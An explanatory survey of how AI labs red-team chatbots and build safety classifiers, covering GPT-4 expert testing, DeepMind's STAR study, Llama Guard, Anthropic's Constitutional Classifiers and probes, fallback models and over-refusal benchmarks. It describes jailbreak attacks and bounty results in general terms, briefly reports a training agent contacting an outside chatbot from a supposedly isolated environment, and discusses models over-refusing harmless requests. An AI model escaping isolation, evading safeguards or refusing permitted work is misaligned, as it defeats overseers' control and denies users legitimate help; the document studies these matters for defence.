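GPT-4 was far more capable than the chatbots of 2020. According to OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), the model scored in the top 1% on the semi-final of the US biology olympiad, while GPT-3.5 scored at about the 32nd percentile. Testers now had to ask whether a reply would help someone do serious harm, as well as whether it would offend someone.

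People know whether a remark offends them, so a developer can ask several and count the answers. But judging whether instructions for making a toxin would work takes expertise, because that is a question of fact and untrained raters could all agree and still be wrong.

The answer also depends on what a person could do without the model. If a search engine gives the same information just as quickly, the model adds little danger. In their sample questions for testers, Ahmad and colleagues ask whether the model refuses on violence and self-harm, but on natural science they ask where its abilities "meaningfully alter the risk landscape" through speed, accuracy, cost or the expertise required.

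A dangerous project also has many steps. Anthropic points out in its case study for the Frontier Model Forum that one alarming output is not enough to cause real-world harm, because the model would have to give precise and reliable information across many tasks. Suppose a project has ten steps and the model's advice on each is right 80% of the time. If the errors are independent and nobody corrects them, all ten steps will be right only 11% of the time. If the advice on each step is right 95% of the time, that figure rises to 60%, but a tester who looks at single replies might barely notice the improvement.

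Anthropic therefore asked specialists to define the most serious threats, the obstacles that stop people from carrying them out, and tasks that would show whether a model could overcome those obstacles. Over six months in 2023, it spent more than 150 hours with biosecurity experts. Its staff taught them to jailbreak the models, or get past their safeguards, and gave them an interface without the usual monitoring. The experts found that the models sometimes produced accurate, detailed, expert-level information, though this was infrequent in most of the areas they studied.

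### What OpenAI's experts found

The table gives some of the findings in OpenAI's system card.

| Area | What GPT-4 could do | Where it fell short |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical, biological and nuclear weapons | Shorten research, in some cases by several hours | Vague, impractical or wrong answers, especially to requests for many steps |
| Computer security | Explain some flaws in short programs; draft deceptive emails | Poor at writing code to exploit the flaws |
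| Propaganda | Rival human propagandists in many domains, especially with a human editor | Invented facts |

The weapons testers put the same questions to GPT-4 and to search engines and compared how long the research took. This was a better test than asking whether a reply sounded dangerous, but OpenAI reports the time saved without saying how many questions or testers there were. OpenAI also concluded that the information would be most useful to people without scientific training, but the time experts save is weak evidence of what a novice could achieve. Measuring that would require novices to do the research and experts to check their answers.

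Andrew White, a chemical engineer at the University of Rochester who tested GPT-4, gave a more alarming account than the card. He told the Financial Times (2023) that the model had suggested a compound that could act as a chemical weapon. With plug-ins that gave it access to scientific papers and a directory of manufacturers, it also found a place to make the compound. According to the card, testers could not get the model to engineer new biochemical substances, although it readily re-engineered some known ones. The plug-ins may explain part of the difference, since OpenAI warned that GPT-4 could be more dangerous when combined with other tools.

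OpenAI also had the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit, test whether GPT-4 could copy itself and gather resources without human help, which had not been a concern with BlenderBot. The center concluded that GPT-4 probably could not yet do so.

The experts who looked at familiar harms found the safeguards incomplete. When asked to express hatred of Jews in a way Twitter would not remove, the early model suggested euphemisms. The released version still produced a sentence expressing "strong disagreement and dislike" towards followers of Judaism. Some versions also gave hedged answers when asked whether women should be allowed to vote.

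OpenAI acknowledged that its choice of experts had shaped the results. Most had advanced degrees or industry experience, and most had ties to English-speaking Western countries. OpenAI thought its way of finding them probably favoured risks that academics and AI companies already had in mind. Experts who are well qualified to assess a chemical recipe can still misjudge insults aimed at groups not represented on the panel.

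### Labels that penalised a dialect

Raters who share a blind spot can make consistent errors. In 2019 Maarten Sap and co-authors found that the labels in widely used collections of tweets, marked for hate speech and abuse, were biased against African American English. Classifiers trained on those labels reproduced the bias and were up to twice as likely to label tweets by African Americans as offensive. Raters were less likely to call a tweet offensive when the researchers told them its probable dialect.

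*Anticipating Safety Issues in E2E Conversational AI* (Dinan, Abercrombie and colleagues, 2021) presented a framework for deciding whether and how to release a chatbot. It cited Sap's work among papers that urged developers to respect communities' norms and ways of speaking when deciding what is offensive. Verena Rieser, then at Heriot-Watt University, and Stevie Bergman, then at Facebook, co-wrote the paper. By 2024 both were at Google DeepMind, where they helped to write *STAR* (Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues, 2024), which treats group membership as a form of expertise.

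*STAR* also cites Facebook's Bot-Adversarial Dialogue and compares its raters' agreement with the levels Facebook and Anthropic achieved. This is better evidence that its methods came from the earlier work than the shared authors are.

Bias against a dialect can also appear without any offensive language. Alvarado Garcia and colleagues describe later work by Hofmann and others, in which language models gave speakers of African American English less prestigious jobs and harsher criminal judgements than speakers of Standard American English. A toxicity classifier would miss this bias. *STAR* probably would too, because it varied the group the chatbot might insult but not the dialect people used when writing to it.

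### How STAR assigned the attacks

Anthropic had let its workers choose what to attack, and many of them returned to the same few subjects. Weidinger and colleagues instead generated each set of instructions from a template with up to five parts:

- a rule to make the chatbot break, such as its rule against promoting hatred;
- how hard to push, from low to high;
- a kind of use, such as looking for information or entertainment;
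- a topic, which the attacker chose;
- for hate speech and stereotypes, a group to target.

The groups came from four labels for race and three for gender, alone or combined. An attacker might have to push hard for a stereotype about Black women while pretending to look for facts. Because the parts of the instructions were combined at random, researchers could see afterwards which ones made failures more likely.

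In January 2024, 225 people attacked a proprietary model in 8,360 conversations, which averaged about 16 turns each. The conversations took 1,614 hours in total, or nearly 12 minutes each, and rating them took another 1,622 hours. DeepMind paid participants by the hour, so they had no reason to rush, unlike Anthropic's workers, who were paid by the set.

Two people rated each conversation on a four-point scale, from "definitely broke the rule" to "definitely didn't", and explained why. Medical professionals rated conversations about medicine, and fact-checkers rated those about public affairs. Members of the targeted group normally rated attacks on that group. When the two ratings were at least two points apart, a third person read the conversation and both explanations and gave another verdict. The third person also had to have the relevant expertise or belong to the relevant group.

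In one case, a user described experiences of racism and the chatbot replied that not all white women are racist. One rater thought the chatbot should not have talked specifically about racism from white women, and the other thought it should not call anyone racist because of race or gender. The arbitrator agreed with parts of both explanations, but decided that the chatbot had only acknowledged the user's experience, that its remark contradicted a stereotype and that it had broken no rule.

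This procedure leaves some disagreements unresolved. "Probably broke the rule" and "probably didn't" are only one point apart, so the raters can reach opposite verdicts without the case going to an arbitrator. Weidinger and colleagues judged the arbitrators' explanations thoughtful, but did not measure whether arbitration made the verdicts more accurate. It is not obvious how anyone could measure this, since there is no independent answer to check the verdicts against.

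### What matching changed

For some attacks on particular groups, DeepMind also collected ratings from people outside the group. The table shows how often each kind of rater thought the chatbot had definitely or probably broken the rule.

| Rule | Raters in the group | Raters outside it | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech | 50% | 41% | below 0.01 |
| Stereotypes | 44% | 41% | 0.37 |
| Both together | 45% | 39% | 0.01 |

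The paper's main text gives 30% instead of 39% for outsiders' ratings on both rules, almost certainly by mistake, because the rate for each rule separately is about 41%. The real difference is about six points, and only the difference for hate speech is statistically significant by itself. Most of these conversations were rated by only one kind of rater, so differences between the conversations may also have contributed to the gap.

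The explanations suggest why the ratings differed. Members of the group more often objected to indirect references and to supposedly positive stereotypes. Outsiders more often objected when the chatbot did not challenge a user's offensive remark, and they gave it more credit for disclaimers. A developer that used only outsiders would therefore report a lower failure rate for hate speech and tend to miss subtler cases.

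Attackers who belonged to the group they targeted showed no clear difference in success from outsiders. They got the model to break the assigned rule 26% of the time, compared with 29% for outsiders. Weidinger and colleagues had drawn half of the attackers from the targeted groups because they expected people to know the stereotypes about their own group best. Group membership seems to matter less for provoking an insult than for recognising it.

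The careful procedure did not produce much more agreement than in Facebook's 2020 data. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.50 on the full scale and 0.47 for a simple yes or no. Weidinger and colleagues regard some disagreement as useful, because a majority vote can hide the view of the people a remark is about. But they also found that raters had read the instructions differently, disagreeing about whether a story containing a stereotype promoted it. A clearer rule could remove that kind of disagreement without discarding anyone's view.

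The random combinations of race and gender revealed differences that testing each separately would have missed. No single race or gender drew significantly more hate speech or stereotypes than another, but certain combinations did. In an exploratory analysis, the model was more likely to produce stereotypes about women of colour than about white men.

All of *STAR*'s participants lived in the United States, and all the attacks were in English. DeepMind couldn't recruit enough non-binary people, Asian men or Hispanic men to meet its targets. Only 1.3% of participants were Muslim, so it would have been hard to extend the method to religion, the subject Microsoft's Zo had handled badly.

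### Opening the test to outsiders

Letting the public in also widens the range of testers. At the hacker conference DEF CON in August 2023, visitors spent three days attacking eight models from leading AI companies. Weidinger and colleagues compared a sample of these conversations with samples from Anthropic's attacks, their own study and ordinary conversations that users had flagged as unsatisfactory. They grouped the conversations into 20 themes, six of which appear below.

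| Theme | Anthropic | DEF CON | STAR | Flagged by users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Help with malicious acts | 21.2% | 0.9% | 1.0% | 0.4% |
| Gender and racial bias, women | 3.7% | 1.2% | 25.5% | 2.1% |
| Racism | 2.0% | 2.1% | 16.2% | 1.7% |
| Personal and financial data, celebrities | 3.2% | 12.7% | 0.2% | 0.8% |
| Advice and recommendations | 0.5% | 0.4% | 1.3% | 30.1% |
| Image analysis and software | 0.0% | 0.3% | 0.0% | 13.5% |

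The DEF CON crowd covered the possible harms unevenly. Many visitors tried to extract passwords or personal details, perhaps because success is easy to prove. Weidinger and colleagues warn that rewards for easily identified harms make attacks cluster like this. The attacks in *STAR* also clustered, but around subjects DeepMind had chosen.

The attacks in all three exercises differed considerably from the problems users reported. Advice and recommendations made up 30% of the flagged conversations but no more than 1.3% of any set of attacks. Users probably flagged some of those answers for being useless rather than harmful, and some users had uploaded images, which the testers could not do. Even so, the gap supports the complaint that red teamers neglect ordinary use.

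Public contests can also produce too much material to check by hand. This was true of one with more than two million interactions, run by an organiser whom Alvarado Garcia and colleagues interviewed. A contest can therefore bring in many human attackers and still depend on automatic judges.

Companies also recruit outsiders more selectively. OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* reports work with more than 100 external red teamers. In July 2026, Microsoft's *Enhancing AI security through global AI red teaming* announced the company's External Red Team Alliance. Microsoft gave money to 18 university laboratories on six continents and is building a network of specialists to join its own tests. It argues that no internal team can match the range of languages, regional knowledge and technical fields that testing now requires. For example, one of Alvarado Garcia's interviewees described how a model responded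 when asked whether long phone use would harm the user's eyesight. It replied harshly and sarcastically in English, but in Chinese it dismissed the worry and encouraged the user to carry on.

The gifts are modest. The University of Washington received $25,000 for a laboratory that studies sociotechnical safety, according to *Professor Emily Tseng's lab receives support through Microsoft's new AI safety initiative* (Pistorius, 2026). NYU (2026) announced the same amount for a group concerned with the longer-term effects of highly capable AI. Microsoft attached no conditions, which protects the researchers' independence but also means they need not spend the money on testing Microsoft's products.

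### Who chooses the harms and who bears the strain

Two interview studies describe red teaming outside the best-known exercises. Alvarado Garcia and colleagues interviewed 22 people, most of them doctoral students and only three from industry. For *Organization Matters* (2025), Ren, Cheon and Li interviewed 17 people in China, including company red teamers, contractors and university researchers. The studies show how decisions are made, but their samples can't establish how common a practice is.

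People who reuse a dataset usually inherit its definition of harm. One of Alvarado Garcia's interviewees had scored attacks with the Bot-Adversarial Dialogue classifier and said the project had "inherited" its definition of toxicity. Other interviewees made their own choices. One favoured requests for illegal advice over fake news about celebrities because illegal advice seemed more serious. Another, collecting examples of stigma, kept those that seemed reasonable to the team and to people living in the United States.

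None of the 22 had worked with experts outside computing on red teaming. One said that a machine could not reliably judge instructions for making poison gas and that the task needed a professional. OpenAI could afford to hire such experts, but the researchers who build many of the public datasets apparently either could not or did not try.

In China, outside rules sometimes determined what testers looked for. An expert who tested a government chatbot received a list of four to five thousand sensitive terms and wrote prompts to see whether the bot would use them. An engineer at an online retailer said the company aimed to be the "second least compliant" on safety, because regulators would go after the worst offender. A red team in that position has little reason to look for harms that the regulator hasn't named.

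Managers could also discourage testers from finding too much. Eleven interviewees said that red teaming began only after the software was built, when a serious fault would be expensive to fix. One recalled a manager hinting on the fifth day of a test that the testers should let the defenders win. Another had broken into the systems behind a weather forecasting product, and the company's leaders angrily ordered the attacks to stop.

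Few of Ren's interviewees drew on research with users, and their answers about whom they were protecting were vague. The exceptions suggest that such research can reveal reactions that experts don't anticipate. Psychologists had helped one company design a therapy chatbot, but users were confused or annoyed when it gave them standard psychological questionnaires.

The strain fell mostly on people with little power. One government project had six junior red teamers facing 17 senior engineers, and another red team consisted of four part-time interns. Most companies offered no formal psychological support for people who read or labelled disturbing material. A woman who tested AI-generated pornography said that managers had gradually given this work to women after men complained that it affected their health and sex lives. Managers thought women were more stable and less likely to leave. This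 is one person's account of one company, and the study had only two female participants, but it shows how matching people to tasks can go wrong. Unlike DeepMind, which treated identity as a source of knowledge about harm, these managers used it to judge who could endure harm.

### Everyday harm and catastrophe

Critics of the move towards dangerous capabilities argue that a company neglects its actual users when its best people spend their time on hypothetical terrorists. Alvarado Garcia and colleagues think that red teams cover a narrow range of risks, favouring those that are easy to measure, matter to regulators or have caused public controversy. Discrimination in job recommendations may affect many people every day without meeting any of these conditions.

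The argument for concentrating on catastrophic risks is that the harm would be so severe. Users will report bad advice and offensive replies, and a company can then correct them, as Microsoft did by withdrawing Tay. But a company cannot undo a biological attack, so it should not wait for a user to discover that a weapon recipe works. Even a small chance of helping with such an attack may therefore deserve more attention than frequent insults. Anthropic worried in 2023 that models without safeguards could make biological misuse easier within two to three years.

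Severe risks are a good reason to hire chemists, but not to leave out everyone else. Everyday harms can be hard to correct after release, because people may never learn that a model has treated them worse than others. The two kinds of testing need different people, since a biosecurity expert has no special ability to judge a stereotype, but they do compete for money and attention. Anthropic reported spending 150 hours with biosecurity experts in 2023, less than a twentieth of the hours DeepMind spent on *STAR*. Experts cost far more per hour, and the companies did other testing too, but hiring a few specialists need not displace a large study of everyday harm.

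It is also unclear how far attention has moved. OpenAI's GPT-4 team included specialists in fairness and misinformation, and the company put more emphasis on misinformation and bias for its image generator, DALL-E 3. Ahmad and colleagues say that the choice between human testers and automated tests depends partly on how mature the automated tests are. Automated tests for hate speech had existed for years, but there were almost none for help with weapons, so it made sense to assign the experts to weapons. This leaves everyday harms mostly to automatic scorers, which may still have the kind of bias that Sap found in 2019.

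## The safety classifier beside the model, from canned replies to 2026 safeguards

Testers can show a developer where a model is dangerous, but the developer still has to prevent harmful replies once the public is using it. Safety training prevents some of these replies, and a separate safety classifier catches many of the others. In 2020, a safety layer raised the share of acceptable replies that Facebook's BlenderBot gave hostile users from 55.0% to 94.4%. The layer added to the running costs and anyone could remove it, so the researchers tried to train the bot to be safe without one.

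### Why training was not enough

Xu and colleagues found that training made the bot safer partly by making it evasive. In one version, a setting controlled how often the bot gave a canned safe reply. Raising it from lowest to highest reduced the share of replies to Reddit conversations that a classifier flagged from 4.5% to 0.4%, but increased the share of canned replies from 17.1% to 83.4%. In friendly chat, canned replies rose only from 0.2% to 2.3%.

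RLHF later gave assistants a wider range of safe behaviour, but it did not reliably protect them against jailbreaks. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) measured how much protection training alone gave. They gave a random tenth of the prompts from an Anthropic red-teaming exercise to several versions of the same assistant. An attack counted as successful if the reply contained at least half as much harmful detail as a model without safety training would typically give.

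| Version | Successful attacks |
|---|---|
| No safety training | about 16% |
| Safety training | about 14% |
| Safety training and a classifier for requests | 2% |
| Safety training and classifiers for requests and replies | 0.5% |

The first rate is low, probably because many testers had softened their questions so much that the answers were of little use. A trained model is also less likely to refuse a softened question, so the comparison may understate how well training works against blunt requests. Even so, the classifiers stopped nearly all the attacks that training had failed to prevent.

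A separate classifier is also practical because a developer can retrain it without changing the main model and switch it off for trusted customers. A company that keeps its model on its own servers controls who can use it without the classifier. Facebook's old objection still holds for downloadable models. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026), which introduces a safety ranking, tests these models without any classifier because the ranking is meant to reflect what a motivated attacker could do.

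### Llama Guard and the written list of hazards

In *Llama Guard*, Inan, Upasani and colleagues at Meta (2023) criticized Perspective and similar services for enforcing one fixed policy and not distinguishing between what a user asks and what an assistant answers. They wanted a classifier that other developers could adapt to their own rules, so they fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 to read the policy along with the conversation.

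Llama Guard receives a numbered list of hazards with a description of each, an instruction to judge either the user or the assistant, and the conversation. It answers "safe" or "unsafe" and, if unsafe, gives the numbers of the hazards. If a user asks how to buy a tiger in America and the assistant suggests stealing one from a zoo, the question is safe, but the answer is unsafe because it encourages a crime. Facebook's earlier layer also checked both sides of a conversation but looked for the same thing in each.

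Developers can change the policy by editing the list. To make the model follow the list rather than its memory of the training data, the researchers sometimes deleted an example's hazard from the list and changed that example's correct label to "safe".

The original list covered violence and hate, sexual content, illegal weapons, controlled substances, suicide and self-harm, and criminal planning. Offensive speech, the main concern of the chatbot researchers, was now only part of one category. When a user expressed an intention to self-harm, even an entirely supportive reply was a violation if it didn't include links to health resources.

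Inan and colleagues built the training data from the opening messages of attacks written by Anthropic's crowdworkers. They had a Llama model write a mixture of compliant and refusing replies, and asked Meta's own red team to label the results. Reusing these messages also passed on the workers' interests. Of the 13,997 opening messages, 3,915 concerned criminal planning but only 166 concerned illegal weapons, a category that included chemical and biological ones. They set aside a quarter of the data for testing, which left about 125 weapons examples for training.

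Inan and colleagues reported that Llama Guard matched or beat existing moderation tools on two public benchmarks. They built it on the smallest Llama 2 model to keep running costs down, though it was still much larger than the classifiers it was meant to replace. In Wan and colleagues' comparison of evaluators, a later version, Llama Guard 3, caught 94% of successful attacks and wrongly flagged 2.0% of failed ones. Its false-alarm rate may well be lower in ordinary chat, because every reply in the comparison was to a harmful request.

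### Training data from a constitution

Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers had the narrower purpose of stopping a model from helping with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Few people could write thousands of realistic examples of such help, and it would be unwise to ask them, so Sharma and colleagues had language models write the examples from a constitution, a list of plain-language rules about what is allowed and what is not. The rules allow a model to explain high-school chemistry, for example, but not how to purify restricted chemicals.

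A model without safety training wrote requests and replies for every category. The researchers translated and paraphrased them to add variety, and generated more attacks automatically, citing DeepMind's 2022 method. Ethan Perez, who led that work, was also a senior author of this paper. The harmless categories were as important as the harmful ones, because they taught the classifiers that a question can mention chemicals without being dangerous. Facebook's 2020 classifier had benefited similarly from safe messages from hostile conversations.

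One classifier checked the request and another checked the reply. The second estimated after every token whether the complete reply would be harmful, and could stop it partway through. BlenderBot's safety layer could wait for the whole reply because the chatbot's replies were short, but people expect a modern assistant's long answers to appear as it writes them.

Anthropic invited 405 people to attack a first version, and about 183 took an active part. It offered up to $15,000 for a single method that would get answers to ten forbidden questions. After what the researchers estimated was more than 3,000 hours of attempts, none of the 113 reports showed a method that got all ten answers in even half the detail an unguarded model would give. But this version refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude's website, so Anthropic could not have released it.

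A second version, trained to block only help with chemical weapons, was far more practical. It blocked more than 95% of a set of automated attacks, including kinds it had not been trained on, while the same model without classifiers blocked 14%. In a sample of 5,000 real conversations, the classifiers led to about 19 more refusals, an increase of 0.38 percentage points. They added 23.7% to the cost of running the model.

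The two best-known results come from different systems. People spent thousands of hours attacking the version that refused almost half of all traffic, while the version with few false alarms was tested only automatically. When the researchers applied the improved method to the broader set of weapons, it refused about 1.74% of traffic, so the lower figure was partly due to covering fewer weapons.

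### A cheaper check, partly inside the model

Anthropic's 2025 reply classifier judged each reply without seeing the request. Dinan and colleagues had shown in 2019 that some messages are harmful only in context, and Anthropic's testers found that judging replies without context was a weakness in its system. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) had one classifier read the request and reply together, then looked for ways to reduce the computation this required.

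Their main idea was to check everything lightly and only suspicious conversations thoroughly. In the final system, the light check is a probe, a simple formula applied to the main model's own internal activity:

$$p_t = \sigma(w^\top a_t + b)$$

Here $a_t$ is a long list of numbers describing the model's activity at token $t$, $w$ and $b$ are values learned in training, and $\sigma$ turns the result into a probability of harm. The main model already calculates $a_t$ to write its reply, so the probe adds almost no computation. The system averages the probe's scores over neighbouring tokens so that one odd word doesn't trigger an alarm.

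Training such a probe is difficult because each label applies to a whole conversation. If two conversations start with the same harmless sentences and only one turns harmful, ordinary training would push the probe towards a 50% probability of harm for the shared opening. Cunningham and colleagues gave most weight to the tokens that the probe scored as most harmful, so it could give the opening a low score without a penalty.

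When the probe flags an exchange, a separate classifier also scores it, and the system combines the two scores with nearly equal weight. This works well because the probe and classifier tend to make different mistakes. The table compares four systems. A serious breach is an attack that obtained answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions, with at least half the usual detail.

| System | Computing cost | Serious breaches per million attempts | Real traffic refused |
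|---|---|---|---|
| Previous generation | 100% | 18.7 | 0.073% |
| Request and reply read together | 150% | 8.9 | 0.038% |
| Light check, then thorough check | 27.8% | 8.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then thorough check | 3.5% | 5.1 | 0.050% |

The costs are given relative to the previous generation's classifiers, not the main model. If those classifiers still added about 24% to the cost of running the model, the new system would add less than 1%.

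Cunningham and colleagues compare their refusal rate of 0.05% with the 0.38% from 2025, but their table gives 0.073% for the previous generation, so false alarms fell less than that comparison suggests. The evidence on security is thin, because the four rates come from 13, 2, 5 and 1 breaches. The final system had one breach in about 198,000 attempts. At the previous generation's rate, that many attempts would produce 3.7 breaches on average, and one or none about 12% of the time. The evidence for the saving in compute is much stronger.

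In 2020, Facebook hoped the bot would respond well without any detector. The probe partly fulfils that hope, since some of the safety check now takes place inside the model, but it only detects harm.

### How many blocked users are innocent

A classifier with a low false-alarm rate can still be wrong about nearly everyone it blocks. Suppose one request in 10,000 is harmful, and the classifier catches 95% of harmful requests and wrongly flags 0.5% of harmless ones. In a million requests, it will catch 95 of the 100 harmful ones and wrongly flag about 5,000 of the 999,900 harmless ones. If every request comes from a different person, about 98% of the people it blocks will have sent harmless requests.

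If $h$ is the share of requests that are harmful, $r$ is the share of those that the classifier catches and $f$ is the false-alarm rate, then

$$\text{innocent share} = \frac{f(1-h)}{f(1-h) + rh}$$

Catching every harmful request would barely change the result, because the harmless requests are so numerous. Reducing the false-alarm rate helps much more.

| False-alarm rate | Harmless requests blocked | Harmful requests blocked | Innocent share |
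|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 5,000 | 95 | 98% |
| 0.05% | 500 | 95 | 84% |
| 0.01% | 100 | 95 | 51% |

A two-stage check works because of the same arithmetic. Cunningham and colleagues' probe sends about 5.5% of traffic to the second classifier. If nearly all the harmful requests are in that group, their share rises from one in 10,000 to about one in 550. The second classifier can then wrongly flag almost 1% of the requests it receives while the whole system flags only 0.05% of traffic.

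At these rates, a single alarm is poor grounds for banning anyone. A developer can reduce the harm from false alarms by making them rarer or less disruptive.

### Claude Fable 5 and the weaker model

Anthropic made false alarms less disruptive when it released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. When a classifier flags a request, a less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead, and Anthropic tells the user. The classifiers cover cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation (training a competing model on Claude's answers). Another classifier covers work on building frontier models, and Anthropic switched it to the same fallback two days after the launch.

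Anthropic also offers the same underlying model as Mythos 5, with some safeguards lifted, to a small group of vetted organisations. Because the classifier is separate from the model, Anthropic can sell one model in two forms.

According to Anthropic, the fallback occurred in fewer than 5% of sessions. In tests where nobody tried to evade the safeguards, the classifiers kept Fable from making any progress on offensive cybersecurity tasks. The launch announcement did not include a false-alarm rate or the amount of computation the classifiers required.

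The 5% is not directly comparable with the earlier refusal rates, because a session can contain many requests. With 20 requests per session, a fallback rate of 0.26% per request would affect about 5% of sessions. That would still be about five times the 0.05% rate in *Constitutional Classifiers++*. Anthropic said it had deliberately made Fable's classifiers cautious.

Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (August 2026) explains that the company launched the model with almost all biology questions blocked so that people in other fields could start using it. Anthropic then rewrote the biology classifier's constitution with advice from experts and retrained the classifier, which cut biology fallbacks by about 85%. If the new version still catches what it should, roughly 85% of the earlier fallbacks were for requests that Anthropic no longer wanted to block. Some questions, such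 as those about symptoms and laboratory results, became easier to ask. Questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design still trigger the fallback, which now goes to the newer Opus 5.

Microsoft's Zo and Facebook's topic classifier had also avoided whole subjects, but Anthropic treated this restriction as temporary and narrowed it within two months.

### From Cheetos to Opus

BlenderBot's safety layer and Fable's fallback both replace a risky reply with a safer one. In 2020, BlenderBot changed the subject, for example to Cheetos, without answering or explaining why. A Fable user whose harmless biology question triggers the fallback still gets an answer from a good model and knows that the model was switched.

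Falling back to a weaker model helps only with harms that grow with the model's capability. A more capable model can give more dangerous help with a cyberattack or a pathogen, so a weaker model's answer on the same subject can be safe enough. Insults and hate speech are as offensive from a weak chatbot as from a strong one, so Facebook would have gained nothing by switching BlenderBot to a smaller model.

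*Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, a commentary on the launch, argues that critics were making the wrong comparison. Anthropic would not have released Fable without the safeguards, so users would have had Opus all the time instead of 5% of the time. This defence of the launch is convincing, at least for people whose work rarely triggers a classifier, but a biologist who paid for Fable in June got very little from it in biology.

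Switching models can also confuse people who need to know which one they are using. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reported that several independent organisations could not fully evaluate Fable because it refused some of their test prompts or sent them to Opus 4.8. Some organisations withheld their private test questions because Anthropic stores all traffic to the model for 30 days. Anthropic wants the stored data partly to identify false alarms, so the policy may improve the classifiers while making outside evaluation harder.

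Users can turn off automatic switching, according to an Anthropic help page. A blocked request then pauses the conversation, and the user can edit the message or send it to a weaker model. Anthropic charges for some requests that it blocks before any output, to make coordinated attacks more expensive. It charges only for blocks related to biology, distillation and frontier model development, where it says false alarms were least common as of September 2026. A wrongly flagged user may therefore pay for a request that Fable never answered.

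### OpenAI's layers

OpenAI also no longer expects any one method to make its models safe. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that Astra was the company's first model to reach its "Critical" level for cybersecurity, which requires stronger safeguards. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* described four layers of protection: training the model to behave as intended, restricting what it can access, blocking dangerous requests and actions, and monitoring for anything the other layers miss.

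OpenAI changes the balance between these layers as a model moves towards release, according to 日本時事新聞's Japanese news summary *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). During research, OpenAI relies mainly on isolation and monitoring because it does not think training alone can yet prevent harm. When employees start using a model for ordinary work, OpenAI adds the same classifiers against cyberattacks and biological weapons that the public version will have. After release, it also uses AI agents and people to investigate suspicious users by looking for patterns across several accounts.

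These investigations are a sensible response to the problem of wrongly blocking harmless users. With a false-alarm rate of 0.5%, only about one harmless user in 7,500 would trigger three or more alarms in 20 requests if alarms were independent. In practice they are not, because a virologist who asks about viruses all day may trigger one alarm after another, so someone still has to find out who the user is. OpenAI has separate programmes that give vetted security specialists and life scientists more capable tools, much as Anthropic does with Mythos.

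OpenAI's monitors watch the model's own behaviour as well as its users. On 20 September, an agent in training sent questions to an outside chatbot from an environment that was supposed to be cut off from the internet. Monitoring detected this within 15 minutes and a person began checking three minutes later, but OpenAI did not stop the work for about another two and a half hours. BlenderBot's safety layer had no such delay, because it replaced the reply automatically.

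The summary by 日本時事新聞 doesn't give a block rate, false-alarm rate or computing requirements for OpenAI's classifiers, so it can't be used to compare them with Anthropic's. Cunningham and colleagues note that OpenAI's 2025 systems, like Anthropic's, used a quick first check. OpenAI's check asked only whether a conversation was about a sensitive subject such as biology, and sent those that were to a classifier that used more computing power. Facebook had trained topic classifiers in 2020, but used them to change the subject rather than to select conversations for closer checking.

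Classifiers of this kind are now one safeguard among several. *Technical Safeguards Against Extreme Misuse of AI*, an August 2026 survey by the AI governance research centre GovAI, lists monitoring alongside training data filtering, later safety training, access controls, and evaluations before release.

### Measuring over-refusal

Zo's users discovered its over-refusal by themselves. *XSTest* (2023) tested for the problem systematically, using safe requests that superficially resemble unsafe ones. Several leading models refused too many of them, and the paper attributed this to oversensitivity to certain words. One version of Llama 2 explained how to blow up a balloon, while a more cautious version replied that the question was "not meaningful". The detectors that Henderson and colleagues used in 2017 had made the same kind of mistake about "killing a process". Changing the developer's standing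 instructions to a model shifted its behaviour, but not consistently enough to make it both safe and helpful.

By 2025 developers were using such tests to set their classifiers' thresholds. Sharma and colleagues looked for the thresholds that caught the most jailbreaks within fixed limits on false alarms. The classifiers were allowed to add up to five percentage points to the refusal rate on OR-Bench, a test of over-refusal, but only half a point on longer conversations from WildChat, a collection of real chats. The looser limit for OR-Bench makes sense because it is full of difficult cases that most users rarely send.

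The Artificial Analysis Safety Index, launched on 1 December 2026, gives models a single score that reflects both how often they answer harmful requests and how often they refuse harmless ones. It combines five tests, including a version of OR-Bench, and uses harmful and harmless requests about the same kinds of harm. Without the harmless requests, a model that refused everything would get the top score, a problem already familiar from 2020. The index gives more weight to refusing harmful requests because it covers only harms with no legitimate use. It leaves out bias and other subjects where the right answer is a matter of judgement and where refusals are often hardest to assess.

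It also matters whether a test covers the model alone or the whole product. In the system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic reported very low over-refusal on subjects such as user wellbeing and bias. At the time, Fable's classifiers were diverting almost every question about biology. A biologist and a novelist could therefore have formed opposite but accurate impressions of the same product.

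Facebook's measure of engagingness penalized dull or abrupt safe replies as well as refusals. Over-refusal tests measure only whether the model answered, which is easier to score automatically. They would count a fallback to Opus 4.8 as an answer, even if the user found it much worse than Fable's would have been. But these newer tests deliberately use requests near the boundary between safe and unsafe, which the friendly conversations of 2020 rarely approached.

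## Three chatbot harms named in 2021 and two failures of 2025

Safety classifiers mostly detect dangerous requests and answers. A chatbot can also do harm by agreeing with somebody who is angry, deluded or ill, even when neither the message nor the reply looks alarming alone. In *Anticipating Safety Issues in E2E Conversational AI* (2021), Dinan and colleagues treated this as one of three main ways a chatbot can be unsafe. In 2025, OpenAI and xAI each released an update that failed in roughly this way.

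### Saying it, agreeing with it and giving bad advice

In the Tay effect, or instigator effect, a chatbot itself produces harmful content. Tay's tweets are the obvious example. The harm can also depend on the audience, as when the chatbot Alana read out a news article that said Santa Claus was definitely dead, which would upset children but not adults.

In the ELIZA effect, or yea-sayer effect, a chatbot agrees with something harmful or answers it badly. When researchers told Microsoft's Zo that women exaggerate their problems at work, it replied "Heck women:(". Dinan and colleagues named the effect after ELIZA, Joseph Weizenbaum's 1960s chatbot, which reflected users' statements back to them without understanding what they meant. Other writers usually use "ELIZA effect" to mean people's tendency to believe that such a program understands them.

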